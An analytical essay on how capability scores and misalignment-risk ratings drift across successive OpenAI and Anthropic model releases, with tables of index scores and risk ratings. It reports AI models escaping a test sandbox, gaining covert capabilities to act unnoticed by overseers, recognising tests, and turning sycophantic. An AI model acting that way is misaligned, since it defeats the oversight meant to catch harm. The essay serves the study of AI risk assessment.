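Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI released eleven models that each scored higher than every earlier model in Epoch's table.

Suppose someone fully assessed the first of these, o3, and OpenAI could then accept any model that scored at most 4 points above the previous record-setter. Both the full assessment and the 4-point limit are invented. A rising score is the drift that matters here, because a more capable model can do more harm. The rises in the table come from unrounded scores where Epoch gives them.

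| Model | Released | Score | Rise since the model before | Rise since the last assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | – | Assessed at the start |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 148.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 | 3.3 | 6.7, so assess |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
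| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.9 | 1.7 | 4.2, so assess |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

The largest single step is 3.3 points, so every model passes. But GPT-5.5 Pro scores 14.2 points above o3, more than three times the tolerance, and nobody would have had to assess anything in between.

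The last column applies the same 4-point limit to the total change since the last assessed version. Under this rule, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro each need a full assessment. Every model accepted by comparison is then within 3.4 points of a directly assessed model.

The result of the step rule also depends on how the reviewer orders the models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro on the same day. GPT-5.2 Pro passes if the reviewer compares it with GPT-5.2, a rise of 1.0 point, but fails if the reviewer compares it with the previous Pro model, GPT-5 Pro, a rise of 4.2 points. A developer could therefore pass the step rule by releasing an intermediate model alongside the one it wants to sell. This would not work under the cumulative limit, because both GPT-5.2 models are well over 4 points above o3.

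### Changing the limit

| Cumulative limit | Models that need a full assessment after o3 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| 3 points | GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 4 |
| 4 points | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 |
| 5 points | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 |
| 8 points | GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 |
| 15 points | None | 0 |

With a limit of 4 points, the two assessments fall twelve weeks apart. With a limit of 2 points, OpenAI would need five assessments in under nine months, and GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro came out only four weeks apart, barely the 20 working days that the EU Code suggests for one evaluation. A long assessment could also use up much of a new model's time in the lead, since Epoch found that models at the top of its index since GPT-4 have stayed there for a median of about seven weeks.

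A reviewer cannot tell from the index which of these limits is right. Epoch AI explains that a score is an abstract number, but it also publishes curves that give the expected result on each benchmark for a model with a given score. A reviewer could pick a benchmark relevant to a particular danger, decide what result would be worrying, and use the curve to find how many points below the corresponding score the last assessed version was. Running that benchmark on every new model and using the index only as a backstop would be better still.

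### Errors, missing models and the choice of measure

The scores are estimates, and their uncertainty is larger than most of the steps. Epoch's ranges for GPT-5 (147.3 to 156.3) and GPT-5.2 (151.2 to 160.3) overlap so much that part of the rise between them could be chance. The ranges for o3 (144.4 to 153.0) and GPT-5.5 Pro (158.4 to 170.3) do not overlap. As with the hospital's screening program, the evidence is therefore much stronger for the total change than for any single step.

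Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 160, one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In the later table, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 and is slightly ahead. GPT-5.4 Pro exceeds the 4-point limit by less than 0.2 points, so a similar revision could remove the need to assess it. The second full assessment would then be of GPT-5.5, seven weeks later. A reviewer should take all the scores from one edition of the index and start an assessment somewhat before the limit. Starting earlier means more assessments, and in the table above a trigger at 3 points doubles the number.

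A list of record-setting models leaves out others that people used. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, is missing because it scored 149.8, slightly below GPT-5. The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is 3.9 points, which only just passes the step rule. The list also leaves out smaller, cheaper models such as GPT-5 mini, which need assessing too.

The most serious limitation is that the index measures capability. The August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o differ by only 0.1 points, but that small gap does not show whether their behaviour changed. An update could make a model much more sycophantic, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, without changing its score. The example tests a rule for spotting drift. OpenAI published safety documents for its releases, so the example is not evidence that it failed to assess these models.

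### Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk

A misaligned model acts on aims that its developer did not intend. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published ratings of the risk that misalignment in its models could contribute to a catastrophe. Several ratings cover models called Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that each pair of Fable and Mythos models is a single underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse.

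The table lists the main claims. An absolute claim is about the level of risk itself, and a relative claim depends on a comparison with an earlier model or report.

| Date | Model | Rating | Kind of claim | New evidence | What it inherits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | Absolute | Review of abilities, behaviour and safeguards | No earlier rating |
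| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | None; "broadly well-aligned" | Absolute, about behaviour only | Tests of behaviour | No rating |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Absolute | Audits of the model; monitoring and security | No rating |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Both | Alignment failures found in the model | A comparison with earlier models |
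| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Catastrophic risks "remain low" | Relative | Tests before release | The capability limit set by Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low | Absolute | Tests before release | Probably the previous risk report |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models | Both | Tests before release | The capability limit set by stronger models |
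| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low | Relative | No new concerning alignment properties | Fable 5's rating |
| August 2026 | Risk Report on Mythos 5 and others | Low | Absolute | Incidents during cybersecurity tests | Experience with earlier models, in part |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Low | Relative | Tests of behaviour and of covert ability | The August report |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Low | Relative | Tests before release | The August report |
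| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Low | Both | Outside tests and new tests of covert action | Probably the August report |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave the first rating in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which they wrote as practice for later obligations. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reviewed it. The report used evidence mostly from before 20 August, and by the time Anthropic published it on 28 October, the company had released two more models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Even a full assessment can therefore be out of date when it is published.

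The next document, the system card for Opus 4.5, reports low rates of undesirable behaviour in Anthropic's tests. This is useful evidence about risk but not a risk rating. In February 2026, Anthropic again rated the risk from a named model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not believe that the model had dangerous goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. It also took safeguards into account, including monitoring of how its staff used the model.

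From May, most of the cards depend on comparisons. Anthropic (2026) said that Opus 4.8 did not advance the company's capabilities beyond Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risks remained low. That rating covers weapons and automated research as well as misalignment, so it is broader than April's rating of "very low", and the change in wording does not show that the risk rose.

For 16 days in June, the summary of the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mistakenly gave the alignment risk as "low". On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" to match the detailed section. In February, Anthropic had also corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, changing the description of which models would get a sabotage report from "all future models" to "all future frontier models" to match the original commitment. Anthropic listed both corrections publicly, but a reviewer who copies a rating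 or a commitment should still record the date they copied it.

### What happened to the rating that Opus 5 inherited

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, contains the plainest similarity argument in the series. The card concludes that Opus 5 posed very low alignment risk because Fable 5 did, and because Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. The conclusion depends on all three premises.

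Three weeks later, the second of them no longer held. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered the August Risk Report on 14 August. The Risk Report focuses on Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, and on an unreleased model called Model 2. It rates the risk as "low", one step above "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

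The evidence about Mythos 5 changed between June and August, although the model did not. The comparison in the Opus 5 card may still be correct, since Opus 5 could be as safe as Fable 5, but the "very low" rating no longer follows from it. From 14 August, a reviewer should have listed Opus 5 as "low" too, unless there was separate evidence that it was safer than its reference version. The August report could not settle this, because it covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, nine days before Opus 5 came out.

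Such corrections are easy to miss in a chain, as happened with the pelvic meshes that relied on ProteGen. Anthropic did apply the new rating to the models it released in September. A developer could go further by listing every later model that relies on a rating beside that rating, and revising them all together.

### Increases that leave the rating unchanged

When a risk scale has so few steps, risk can drift a good deal without changing the rating. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" for both Opus 4 in 2025 and Opus 5 in July 2026, but did not consider the two equal. In April, it described the risk from Mythos Preview as higher than for previous models, and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 reported an increase over earlier Sonnet models.

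The qualifications therefore matter as much as the rating. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the full rating for that model as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview." This wording compares the risk with that of a fixed group of older models, so readers can see that the April increase remains. If Anthropic had written only that the risk was no higher than for Fable 5, the statement could have been true, but readers would not have seen the earlier increase.

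Something similar may be happening within the "low" rating. The August rating rests partly on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without overseers noticing. In September, Anthropic found these capabilities somewhat stronger in Mythos 5.1 than in previous models, but not strong enough to raise the risk above the August assessment. In November, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, which quotes the system card, Mythos 5.2 did better than earlier Claude models on several tests of covert ability, especially when overseers could not see its reasoning. Anthropic again kept the rating at "low".

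Both decisions may be right. Anthropic gave a better kind of reason in November, because it relied on the model's low absolute performance in new tests of covert action as well as its similarity to an earlier model. Since those tests are new, a reviewer would also want to see how Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 score on them. The reviewer would also want a threshold, such as the success rate at which Anthropic would stop calling the risk low. How much the two increases in ten weeks matter depends on how much room is left below that threshold.

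In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz raises the objection to the tolerance premise about a real series of releases. He tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is still low, but complains that such judgments rest on impressions. When results rise, Anthropic decides whether the new model has crossed a line. In his biology example, graders estimated that reproducing some teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the same question about Opus 5.5. He thinks this improvement probably did not cross the line, but he doubts that the method would give any warning before an improvement that did, and he asks what result would have been high enough.

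Some results have improved over the same period. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine the model. Most of the tasks could not be solved without escaping. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox.

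| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a good way to present a chain because it compares five models on one test and includes Mythos 5, the last assessed version. The fall is large, but part of the improvement could come from models recognising the test. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

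The choice of reference version also matters for behaviour. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. Anthropic reported both results, but a company that wanted to show only progress could have left out the comparison with Opus 5. If a company compared each model only with the latest release, it would not have reported the improvement over Mythos 5.

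### What outsiders cannot establish

The August rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends partly on earlier models. One of the report's main claims is that the covered models are very unlikely to have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way Anthropic trained the covered models, and direct tests of them. Anthropic rates such a misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line of evidence, but as "very unlikely" on all four together.

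Combining them is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons, but the first and last could fail together. If Anthropic's tests cannot detect a certain kind of misalignment, they would have missed it in the earlier models and would miss it again in the new ones, so an uneventful history would add little. Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A comparison with earlier models would not predict such a change.

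Anthropic removed parts of several reports before publishing them, including a whole appendix from its first Risk Report under the 2026 policy. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how to get round a safeguard. For the 2025 pilot report, METR saw all the removed text and commented on whether Anthropic was right to remove it. That gives readers some assurance, though they still cannot check the evidence themselves.

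**Evidence may come from a different version than the one released.** According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5.2 is a variant of an internal model called Model 3, and METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the released model. Testing a stronger version can be a cautious way to assess dangerous abilities. But such a test is evidence of how the released model behaves only if the two versions behave alike, and outsiders have little information to check an argument that they do.

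The Mythos 5.1 card runs to more than 200 pages, so the model has been tested. Anthropic's stated practice is also sound in one important respect. Each card describes how the new model changes the assessment in the latest risk report, so the reference point does not move with every release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 follows this practice by citing the August report for its rating of "low". But the cards state their conclusions in words, and an outsider cannot add "somewhat stronger" to "stronger" and compare the sum with a limit to see whether an inherited rating still holds. The regular risk reports have to include that comparison.

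Outside reviewers can help most with those reports. The contents list of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026) records that METR questioned the risk report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. METR's agreement supports the current rating, but its criticism matters more for the next models, because their cards will use the same methods.
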